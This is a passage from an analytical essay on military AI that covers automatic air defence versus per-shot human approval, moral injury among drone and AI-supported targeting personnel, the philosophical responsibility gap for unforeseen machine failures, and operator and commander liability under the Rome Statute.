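Ukraine also provides the best argument against requiring a person to approve every interception. Its Octopus interceptor drones can destroy incoming Russian drones without individual approval. Suppose 60 attack drones cross a city's defences in three minutes, and an operator needs six seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 30, so the other 30 get through. If every approval would have been correct, requiring approval would kill people without preventing any mistakes.

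A 2023 Pentagon directive already permits weapons to select and engage targets under an operator's supervision when defending bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast for the operator to decide on each target.

How well the argument works depends on which other aircraft are in the sky. Patriot's automatic mode was dangerous in 2003 because most of the aircraft around it were friendly. Automatic fire is much easier to justify over a city where commanders have closed the airspace. The important human decision then comes earlier, when someone closes the airspace, switches on automatic mode and sets its limits. Commanders can take an hour over these choices if they make them before an attack appears on their screens.

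An operator who watches an automatic system adds some protection, but probably less than the word "supervised" suggests. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, even though they could have taken over at any time.

### The argument from enemy speed

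Some writers extend the case for automatic defence to other parts of war. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a force with a person at the decision step can never act faster than that person, however much AI speeds up the rest, and that an enemy that removes the person from that step could act many times faster. The article limits this argument to operations in which speed decides the outcome, and accepts that people add value in most other military work.

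Its evidence comes mainly from cyberattacks. An industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits two days for a person to approve a repair may now be too late. But engineers can usually restore a network damaged by a bad repair, so these figures are much weaker evidence for removing people from decisions to kill, which can't be undone.

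The article also argues that if the reviewer repeats all of the machine's work, most of the time saved is lost, but if not, the review may be worthless. A reviewer can avoid both problems by checking only what the machine is likely to miss. For example, the software might match a building to its database record in a second, while a person spends five minutes finding out whether the building has a website. According to the article, people still catch some kinds of error that AI is bad at recognising, though these errors will probably become rarer.

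Whether an enemy's speed matters depends on what would happen during the review. An incoming missile will land before a 50-minute review ends. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away, so a commander might reasonably accept a shorter review and a higher risk of error. A building will still be there in 50 minutes, so the enemy's speed elsewhere is no reason to skip the review unless the enemy is about to use the building for an attack.

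The article raises the possibility that an enemy might remove the human check from its decisions to kill, but gives no example of one that has. Chinese military writers disagree about how much command to give machines. If each side drops its checks because it expects the other to do so, both will make more mistakes and neither will gain the advantage it wanted. An army that keeps its checks risks discovering too late that its opponent was faster. It can reduce that risk by preparing automatic defences against missiles and drones while keeping a full review of strikes on buildings.

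## Psychological strain on personnel

A reviewer who approves a target after a quick look may later learn that it was a school. The distress can last for years, even if the mistake began with a machine and the reviewer broke no rules.

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* includes acts that complied with the rules of engagement among the causes of moral injury, because soldiers can follow those rules and still believe they did wrong.

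### Moral injury, PTSD, burnout and fatigue

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, coined the term "moral injury" because post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not seem to explain his patients' suffering. According to *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), Shay thought PTSD described reactions to mortal danger that persist after the danger has passed. It did not capture the effects of betrayal by someone in authority, Shay's main concern, or of a soldier's own wrongdoing, which other researchers emphasised.

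| Condition | Usual source | Common signs |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Exposure to death, injury or mortal danger | Flashbacks, hyperarousal, a strong startle response |
| Moral injury | A violation of one's moral beliefs, or betrayal by someone in authority | Guilt, shame, sorrow, withdrawal from other people |
| Burnout | Prolonged bad working conditions | Exhaustion, cynicism about the work, a sense of doing it badly |
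| Fatigue | Too little sleep or too many hours awake | Tiredness, lapses of attention |

Sleep relieves fatigue and better working conditions may relieve burnout, but neither will change a soldier's belief that they helped to kill a child. One person can have several of these conditions at once. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2026) reports that PTSD severity and moral injury correlated at 0.47 to 0.58 among Ukrainians three years into the full-scale war. The overlap is substantial, but far below the correlation of 1 expected if the two were the same condition.

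Many people go through a morally troubling event without lasting injury. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, which pools earlier surveys, estimates that 59% of armed forces personnel have experienced a potentially injurious event. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 Swedish veterans (26% of the sample) reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight of them scored above the cut-off for moral injury.

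### How a machine might cause moral injury

Suppose an operator sends an autonomous weapon to attack tanks, but it attacks a bus. The operator didn't choose the bus and couldn't have predicted the error. Alexander, a US Navy officer, argues that the operator may still feel answerable, because people can become so closely involved with a machine that they experience its acts as partly their own. He calls this "moral enmeshment".

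He compares the operator to a Marine who fires a rifle. The Marine can't control the bullet once it leaves the barrel, but still feels responsible if it hits a bystander. Similarly, a company commander may carry the burden of a crime that one of their Marines chose to commit.

Alexander also cites bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones, and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. This is good evidence of attachment but weak evidence of guilt, since teams have few reasons to feel guilty about a bomb-disposal robot.

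A more persuasive comparison comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people shouldn't blame him, but they would expect him to feel terrible, and might think less of him if he didn't. An operator could feel the same about the bus. But regret does not always become a lasting injury. The cases also differ because the driver was steering the lorry, while the operator may not have been watching when the weapon attacked.

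An unknown failure mode could ease operators' distress or worsen it. Some might take comfort from learning that nobody could have foreseen the error. Others might keep looking for a point where they should have acted differently, and the only one they find might be the decision to launch.

Powerlessness may add to the harm. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* reports on a survey of 2,941 people in which the stressful deployment experiences that most strongly predicted moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat. An operator who sees an autonomous weapon turn towards the wrong target, too late to stop it, could feel both responsible and powerless. The survey did not ask about machines, so this is an extrapolation.

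People can take responsibility for a decision even after every source of information has misled them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. But he had given the order himself, with no AI involved, and he doesn't describe the result as moral injury. He also thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. If a machine prevented such mistakes, it would also prevent the guilt that follows them.

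### Studies of drone crews

The closest evidence comes from crews of remotely piloted aircraft, who fly and fire through a video link. They face no physical danger, but the camera can give them a close view of the people they kill. The Independent Medical Expert Group's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report to the British government, explains that crews may watch a target for days, become familiar with his family, and then see the family react to his death. They then go home at the end of the shift. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper drone crews, examines how the "visual intimacy" of watching targets by camera can make them seem human again.

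Drone personnel have lower rates of PTSD than these descriptions might suggest. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) describes an online survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. On a standard questionnaire, 44 of them (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD.

*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used medical records. Between 2012 and 2014, doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of 2,856 drone operators and 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers. After adjusting for differences such as age and time since combat, the researchers estimated that operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower. Operators were also less likely to be screened, which could have hidden some cases, but those who were screened scored no worse than other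 soldiers.

The Army and Air Force percentages aren't directly comparable, because questionnaires identify people with symptoms, while medical records show only those with a diagnosis. Small studies elsewhere also found little PTSD. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical cases among 41 Israeli operators, though those with more than three years in the job had higher depression scores.

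PTSD rates can miss other psychological strain. In a survey of 40 RAF operators, none had probable PTSD, but 70% thought their emotional state was impairing their work. The Independent Medical Expert Group suggested burnout as a possible explanation. The survey had no comparison group and took place at an away day that included a briefing on stress, which may have influenced the answers.

Fewer studies have examined moral injury itself. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 370 people on how often they had experienced each of 16 kinds of combat event through a screen, and how much support they received from colleagues and leaders. They compared the answers with scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale. Events that involved non-combatants, or that left people feeling responsible, were especially strongly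 linked to moral injury scores. People with more support from their leaders tended to report less betrayal.

The scale covers events that people see as wrongs or betrayals, so a high score doesn't show that a person has a lasting injury. Someone who has watched more civilians die has also had more chances to witness something they consider wrong, so part of the link may come from this overlap between the questionnaires.

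In the 2019 survey, personnel who more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria, whether or not they had anticipated the risk. This result is the most relevant to machines that fail unexpectedly, and it fits Alexander's argument that people can suffer over harm they did not foresee. But guilt can be a symptom of PTSD as well as a cause, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

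All these crews also had more control than the operator of an autonomous weapon would. On a British Reaper, any crew member can call for an abort until the last few seconds before impact. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may have no such chance, but may also never see the people it kills. Losing control could increase distress and seeing less could reduce it, so the drone studies are not enough to predict the overall effect.

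### Ukraine and AI decision support

The Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) reports interviews with nine leading Ukrainian pilots at a competition in May. The pilots said they slept well and saw their hits as necessary defence. This makes sense if moral injury depends on a person's own beliefs, since someone who is sure that a killing was right has less to feel guilty about. But struggling pilots are less likely to enter a competition or tell a reporter that they are struggling. These pilots are also valued for their flying skill, so the interviews are poor evidence about people who supervise machines that choose targets.

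The evidence is even less direct for users of AI decision support. Ahmed and colleagues link AI tools in civilian work to burnout and "technostress", the strain of keeping up with complex technology. They also warn that supervising several AI agents can increase a person's workload, because someone must check the extra output. A targeting analyst could face the same problem with much higher stakes, but the review by Ahmed and colleagues contains no measurements from a targeting cell.

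No published study appears to have measured moral injury in a team whose AI selects or recommends targets. In 2025 Alexander wrote that the only data on new military technology and moral distress came from crews of remotely piloted aircraft, and he called his own argument a "theoretical exploration". Colon Rivera and colleagues have since added to the evidence on these crews, but not on AI.

Better figures may come from a study that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the Pentagon must assess PTSD, moral injury, burnout and other conditions among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them. If researchers also record who used AI to find targets, they could begin to compare those people with those who did not.

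### Blame shared with a machine

Alexander's theory depends on operators blaming themselves for what a machine did, but he offers no experiment that tests this in a military team. The robotics research he cites is mixed. Victoria Groom and colleagues write that people who steer a robot remotely may come to feel that it is part of themselves, but that people respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, a machine that chooses its own targets might make its operator feel less guilty than a drone flown by hand would, because the operator could blame the machine as they would a colleague.

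Researchers could test this with a simulated patrol in which one group of soldiers chooses the targets and another launches a machine that chooses for them. Both groups would then learn that the same attack had killed civilians. The researchers would ask the soldiers how much they blamed themselves, the machine, its makers and their commander, and ask again some months later. A third group could receive a warning about the machine's fault beforehand. The test should also include successful attacks, since operators might take credit for a machine's successes but blame it for its mistakes. Because nobody dies in a simulation, the experiment would measure blame better than moral injury.

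### Could the machine lighten the burden?

The opposite hypothesis is that autonomous weapons create moral distance. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Alexander, presumes that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and treat this expected reduction as an ethical reason to deploy the weapons.

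The Army's low rate of PTSD among drone operators gives the idea some support, though PTSD and moral injury are different conditions and the comparison group includes infantry. Distance might also delay the distress rather than prevent it. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who suggests that people who kill from far away may not come to terms with it until long after their service.

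The total burden could fall even as each person's share rises. Suppose 20 people using Maven do the work of 2,000, as at the American corps mentioned earlier, and ten mistaken strikes each leave one reviewer with a painful memory. At most one person in 200 would have such a memory in a staff of 2,000, but a staff of 20 would have one mistaken strike for every two people. If AI halved the number of mistakes, the smaller staff would still have one for every four people.

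Soldiers and their families would welcome relief from psychological strain, but Scharre cautions that "someone should bear the moral burden of war." Ahmed and colleagues warn of "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress leave ethical and legal responsibility to a system that seems objective. A reviewer who expects to feel nothing after a mistaken strike may take less care to prevent one.

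An army can encourage operators to take care before a strike without relying on their suffering afterwards. It can give reviewers more time and tell them when they were wrong. Guilt is a poor safeguard because it comes after the deaths and can hurt a careful operator more than a careless one. Relief from guilt is reasonable for an operator who could not have prevented the harm, but more worrying in one who had an hour to check the target and didn't use it.

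An operator may also lose any relief if the army blames them for a failure they could hardly have prevented, which would make them a "moral crumple zone". Shay's definition of moral injury would cover this betrayal even if the operator felt no guilt about the strike.

### Staffing, rest and care

Armies should limit working hours whichever hypothesis is right. In the 2019 survey, people who worked at least 51 hours a week were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria. Other American drone operators blamed their exhaustion mainly on long hours, shift work, boredom and family problems, not on combat. When the Independent Medical Expert Group reported, one RAF squadron was still working 10- to 12-hour shifts, six days on and three off. More staff would allow shorter shifts but would use up some of the personnel savings that make AI attractive.

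Limits on working hours also have to apply during important missions, when a tired operator could do the most damage. Tanner Yackley, a former American drone sensor operator, told the Special Operations Association of America about "seat locks", which kept experienced operators at their posts after a shift of eight to 12 hours. This is one person's account.

If machines can cause moral injury, rest alone won't be enough. Colon Rivera and colleagues recommend specialised debriefings after events that involve non-combatants or leave personnel feeling responsible, and training for leaders in how to support their crews. After an AI failure, the debriefing should include the analysts and reviewers as well as the person who fired. As soon as investigators know what the machine did and whether these people could have stopped it, they should be told, because they may otherwise blame themselves for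 something they couldn't have prevented.

Trauma Risk Management, a British programme in which trained colleagues support each other after a traumatic event, was not yet available to RAF drone crews in 2020. The Independent Medical Expert Group noted that personnel generally found it helpful but that evidence of its effectiveness was lacking. Armies that introduce such programmes for AI-enabled teams should therefore measure whether they work.

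Even if machines mostly reduce psychological strain, armies will still need to check on people after they leave the service, in case distress appears late. The Independent Medical Expert Group recommended long-term monitoring of drone crews' physical and mental health, with a suitable comparison group. The same records could show whether people who worked with autonomous systems fare better or worse than those who made every decision themselves.

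Whether people seek care also depends on the consequences for them. Yackley said that taking a common type of antidepressant put operators on non-flying status. That may be a sensible safety rule, but it gives operators a reason to hide their symptoms. If they do, low rates of diagnosis would be less reassuring.

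## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a failure nobody foresaw

Whether an operator feels guilty about a strike does not show whether they deserve blame for it. For two decades philosophers have argued about who deserves the blame when a machine kills the wrong people in a way that nobody predicted. If nobody does, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should answer for the harm although nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Some philosophers conclude that armies should not use such machines.

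### The responsibility-gap argument

The argument combines the work of two philosophers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for what learning machines do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. Applied to unknown failures, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they foresaw it and had control over it.
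2. When a machine fails in a way that nobody knew about, the operator, the commander and the designer all lacked that foresight and control.
3. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths.
4. Armies therefore may not use machines that are likely to kill people through such failures.

Matthias starts with how people normally divide responsibility for a tool. The manual describes what the tool will do, and users who follow it accept responsibility for the results. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

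Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was relying on experience it had gained on Mars. The programmer also could not have removed every error in advance, because such a machine learns by trial and error.

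Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the gap. Sparrow instead argues for a ban. He considers whether the designer, the commander or the machine could be responsible. The designer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander's order did not determine which target it would attack. And nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow's objection rests partly on respect for the dead, since an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats their lives as worthless.

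The argument also applies to machines that neither learn in the field nor choose their own targets, because they too can fail in unknown ways. An image classifier that never changes after delivery can still contain an error that nobody has found.

### Three operators and one wrong strike

Suppose software recommends a strike on an ammunition depot, but an undiscovered fault has swapped the depot's coordinates with those of a clinic. In each of three versions of the case, a different operator approves the strike and the patients die. Each operator has a separate map, which takes five minutes to open and check.

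- **Adams** has 50 minutes. The map shows a clinic at the coordinates, but he doesn't open it.
- **Baker** has 90 seconds. The map shows the clinic, but she has no time to open it.
- **Clarke** has 50 minutes and opens the map. The clinic moved into an old warehouse last week, and the map still shows a warehouse.

Baker's 90 seconds may be plausible. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived target recommendations that they can't fully audit, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

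All three operators approved the same recommendation with the same result, and none of them knew about the fault. Adams still plainly did something wrong, so blame cannot depend only on whether an operator foresaw the failure.

### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

People often deserve blame for harm they did not foresee. A driver who reverses without looking doesn't expect to hit a child, but is still negligent for failing to take reasonable care. Similarly, Adams did not know about the clinic because he had failed to check, so he is to blame for not knowing. The premise that blame requires foresight is therefore too strict. A more plausible premise is that a person must have foreseen the harm or been able to discover the danger with reasonable care.

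People far from the strike can also be culpably ignorant. An engineer may have seen the software swap coordinates in a trial and told nobody, or a supplier may have skipped an affordable test that would have exposed the fault. Both could have prevented the strike on the clinic, even though they didn't know it would happen.

A defender of the argument can reply that ignorance is culpable only if the earlier mistake that caused it was culpable too. Suppose Adams's instructor had told him that the software already compared its coordinates with the map. Adams would then have had a reason not to open the map. The instructor may have relied on a supplier's briefing written by someone who had misunderstood the engineers. An investigator could trace the error back to its source without finding anyone who had knowingly skipped a step they should have taken.

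Some philosophers accept that nobody is to blame in such a case, because they think all blame must lead back to someone who knowingly did wrong. Others think a person can deserve blame simply for failing to notice what they should have noticed. There is good reason to doubt the first view, because it would excuse much ordinary carelessness, including that of many drivers who forget to look behind them.

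In the Minab case, some Centcom staff reportedly believed, mistakenly, that Maven would flag stale intelligence. Whether they were at fault depends partly on who gave them that idea and whether they had reason to doubt it, and no public account settles either question. The senior officers who reportedly approved records marked as needing fresh checks have a weaker excuse, because they knew the information might be out of date.

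Clarke is harder to blame, since he checked and found nothing wrong. If the supplier and commander were equally careful, perhaps nobody in his case was culpably ignorant. If Clarke had left the map closed, an army could reasonably discipline him for the same lapse as Adams. But his lapse would not have caused any deaths, as Adams's did, because opening the map would not have saved anyone.

### Foreseeing that a machine will fail, but not how

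A commander can expect a machine to fail without knowing what the failure will be. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike in n is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 63% for 1,000 strikes and 99.3% for 5,000. A commander who approves a plan for 5,000 strikes can be almost certain that at least one will be wrong, and controls whether the plan goes ahead.

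This kind of foresight matters most in Baker's case. The officer who set the 90-second limit did not know about the swapped coordinates, but could have known that reviewers would not have time to open the map and would miss any error that only the map could reveal.

Baker's responsibility depends on whether she could refuse. If she could have rejected an unchecked target without penalty, approving it was partly her choice. If the depot appeared to hold missiles about to be fired at her side, approving the strike may have been reasonable given the information she had.

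Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance neither rules out an error nor helps to decide who is responsible for one. He is right that a percentage can't identify who is responsible, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm. A surgeon who recommends an operation that kills one patient in a hundred is responsible for recommending it, even without knowing which patients will die.

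The surgeon's case also shows the limit of this objection. If the operation was the patient's best chance, the surgeon did nothing wrong by recommending it and doesn't deserve blame for the death. Similarly, the commander must be able to justify the risk of a wrong strike, but a commander who can may not deserve blame when one happens. The commander has more to justify than the surgeon, because the patients in the clinic, unlike the surgeon's patient, never agreed to the risk.

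### Weapons that nobody supervises

Wood argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026) that responsibility can stay clear even if nobody can intervene after a weapon is launched. People can decide beforehand where and for how long it operates, what it carries, and which sensors must agree before it attacks. In Wood's view, they need to control the rules the weapon follows, but not each shot.

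Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander knowingly took that risk. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but doesn't fully control whom it kills.

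The bulldozer problem is a known weakness, but some of Wood's limits would also work against failures that nobody has discovered. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, whatever is wrong with its software. A single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. An instruction to switch off after an hour is less dependable, because the unknown fault might affect it. A commander who can't predict how a weapon will fail can still limit the damage, and is responsible for choosing those limits.

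Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Those are the machines most like Matthias's rover, so the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Wood also requires commanders to know a weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. This condition is awkward when the fault is hidden, because a commander may reasonably but wrongly believe they understand the weapon.

Sparrow excuses the commander because the weapon chooses its own target. Wood replies that machines don't choose and only carry out processes that people have set in motion. If Wood is right, Sparrow loses one reason for excusing the commander, but Matthias's reason still holds, because a machine can be unpredictable without making choices. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

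In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow questioned whether the drone was fully autonomous. A person had chosen gas tanks as the type of target and sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. That person could expect people to be there, so we need not look for a responsibility gap.

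Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but his case no longer rests only on the responsibility gap. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he conceded that several criticisms of these weapons did not rule out using them ethically in limited roles against particular kinds of target. He then looked for a deeper objection in the philosophical foundations of the rules for fighting a just war.

Wood thinks decision-support software can pose a greater moral danger than an autonomous weapon. The person who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the attack beforehand. Someone who receives a finished recommendation may defer to it and stop exercising judgement, which Wood calls "will-offloading". Baker is formally in the loop, but she may have less control than a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a carefully chosen area.

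That comparison is convincing for Baker but not for decision support in general, because Wood compares a carefully used weapon with carelessly used software. Clarke used decision support and still made his own check. A careless commander could let software propose an autonomous weapon's limits and approve them without reading them. Wood accepts that design and training affect how much people defer.

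### Whether someone must answer for every death

War includes deaths for which nobody deserves blame. A soldier fires at an enemy, and a child runs round the corner while the bullet is in the air. Matthias accepts that such accidents happen. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Armies could not use rifles if killing in war were permissible only when someone could be blamed for every mistake.

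Sparrow could reply that the soldier at least chose to fire and can explain why. He could also distinguish a single accident from a practice. An army that expects five wrong strikes in 5,000 and goes ahead has accepted those deaths as a matter of policy. But then the people who adopted the policy can answer for the deaths.

The argument's most serious weakness is that "answer for" has two meanings, both mentioned at the start of Matthias's paper. It can mean explaining one's intentions and beliefs when asked, or being a fair target for resentment and censure. It is plausible that someone must be able to explain every killing in war. Even after Clarke's strike, a commander could explain why the army used the software, how the army had tested it and why the depot was worth attacking. But the conclusion follows only if "answer for" means being to blame, and it is much less plausible that someone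 must always be to blame.

A defender might say that this explanation isn't enough because it accounts for the army's decision to use the software but not for why the software swapped the coordinates. The patients' families could reasonably want to know both. But human mistakes can't always be fully explained either. A soldier who panicked may never be able to say why he fired at one figure and not another.

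A person can also accept responsibility in advance. Under Devitt's advance control directives, commanders would do this before deploying an autonomous weapon. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* suggests a similar arrangement for AI systems that influence decisions to go to war, in which someone takes responsibility for what the system decides. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares the people who use such systems to dog handlers.

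Navies already expect something like this of captains. Filler explains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that a captain who is asleep during a negligent collision can still lose her command. She is responsible for building a crew that can sail safely without her.

But accepting responsibility doesn't make a person guilty. The captain may have to explain the collision and give up command of her ship without deserving moral blame. The arrangement can also be unfair, as when a lieutenant must sign for 5,000 strikes by a weapon that he can neither refuse nor limit, because the army is then only choosing in advance whom to punish. Someone who accepts responsibility for a machine should at least be able to see its test results and stop its use.

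Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. This seems too strong for a fault that no affordable test could have revealed, unless using the machine at all was negligent. Filler comes close to saying it was, because he thinks commanders must not use a system they can't reliably understand in the conditions they face. His conclusion about very opaque machines is therefore close to Sparrow's, although he rejects a general ban. He adds that a commander who refuses a more precise AI system may be responsible for civilian deaths it would have prevented.

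### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the failure, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

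A publication of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, quotes Joi Ito's example of a self-driving car. The person supervising it on a dull road can't realistically pay attention the whole time, but is still responsible if it crashes.

Baker could easily become a moral crumple zone. Her name and the time of her approval are in the software's log, but the 90-second limit is in a planning document from months earlier. Filler warns against confusing such a record with accountability. A log can help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they still have to decide who should answer for it. He also describes how senior leaders can escape blame by claiming that they lacked knowledge or control, which leaves their subordinates to take the blame.

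An army can make both mistakes in the same case. Suppose it reprimands Baker for approving an unchecked target but takes no action against the officer who set the time limit, on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the swapped coordinates. It then blames Baker too much and the officer too little. The army has accepted ignorance of the fault as an excuse for the officer but not for Baker, who knew no more about it and had less power to prevent the harm.

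Correcting one mistake can make the other more likely. An army determined to hold someone responsible for every failure will often blame the operator, while one determined to protect operators may excuse Adams.

The Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 in 2003 may be a real example of a responsibility gap. There was a gap if nobody could reasonably have foreseen how the standby rule, automatic mode and a false track would combine. The Army board nevertheless blamed the person nearest to the launch, recommending a reprimand for the officer who gave the order.

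The Iranian embassy that named two American officers after the Minab strike may have made the same mistake, since no public evidence shows that either officer could have discovered the target was a school.

### Responsibility and compliance

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thinks much of the debate treats responsibility too narrowly. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she writes that nobody has closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes wider moral responsibility seriously. Researchers and officials have focused on building "responsible AI" that complies with the law of war and other legal requirements. Schwarz considers this work important but objects that a lawful act can still be unethical. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to other people, so that those affected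 by an attack must count as human beings, not as data points.

An official review of Clarke's strike might close the case after finding that the supplier had tested the software, the commander had set lawful limits and Clarke had opened the map. On Schwarz's view, the people in charge would still owe the patients' families an answer, even if everyone had followed the rules.

The Latin origin of a word is weak evidence of what people owe each other now. Compliance also has moral value, since a rule requiring reviewers to open the map might have led Adams to open it. Schwarz's objection is stronger against the view that compliance is enough, but it doesn't settle who should face the families.

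She also wants people to ask whether their present choices will probably lead to a more violent future. Checking each strike for compliance can't answer that. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 1% to 0.5%, but lets an army carry out 4,000 strikes instead of 1,000. The number of wrong strikes then rises from 10 to 20, even though every strike could have passed its legal review and every reviewer could truthfully say that the software had made mistakes less likely.

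## What the law asks of operators, commanders, suppliers and states

A lawful strike can still be wrong, as Schwarz argues, but the law determines who can go to prison, who has to pay and which procedures have to change. It has separate rules for individuals, companies and states, so a strike can breach a state's obligations even if no one has committed a crime.

### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the main war crimes. They include intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will clearly be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Article 30, a person normally commits a crime only by acting with intent and knowledge. For a result such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary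 course of events".

An operator who attacks a clinic because software labelled it an ammunition depot intends to attack a depot. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the required mental element, and the article doesn't explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable. All three operators in the clinic case would therefore probably avoid conviction at the ICC, even Adams, who had 50 minutes and never opened his map.

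This protection depends on an honest belief. Suppose a fourth operator, Davis, sees the clinic on the map and approves the strike anyway to clear his queue. The software's recommendation doesn't excuse him, because he knew what was there. An operator who leaves the map closed because she suspects it shows a clinic is harder to judge. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have tended to require more than recklessness under Article 30.

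The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and its personnel would normally face a court martial. A court martial could convict Adams of dereliction of duty, a lesser offence for which negligence can be enough. The UN mission on Minab described a failure "beyond negligence". That wording matters because the law distinguishes negligence from more serious fault, although the mission can't convict anyone.

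In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) assess blame in human-machine teams by asking whether a person knew the facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. In one of their scenarios, a pilot attacks a refugee convoy that sensor drones have misidentified as military. The pilot didn't know it was carrying refugees, but might have been able to fly closer and look. In another, hackers make a robot issue false threat warnings, and the soldier teamed with it kills a comrade. If the threat seemed seconds away, the soldier didn't know the warning was false and had little alternative.

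Walker-Munro and Assaad also ask whether a machine has in effect made the decision if it presents the facts so that only one option looks acceptable. A court would probably still treat the person who approved the strike as the one who decided, but the lack of alternatives should reduce that person's blame. Proving that the machine was misleading could be difficult. Walker-Munro and Assaad point out that trade secrets, military secrecy and opaque software can obstruct an investigation, so an operator with a good excuse may be unable to prove it.

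### The commander

Command responsibility is the liability of commanders for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the commander had effective control over the forces;
2. those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try;
3. the commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known of it;
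4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation;
5. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute allows the ICC to convict a careless commander who "should have known" about a crime, even if the commander never wanted it to happen. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, because the ICC tries only people and a machine has no criminal intent. An operator who honestly believed the machine hasn't committed a war crime either. The commander therefore can't be convicted under Article 28, even for ignoring obvious signs that the software was faulty.

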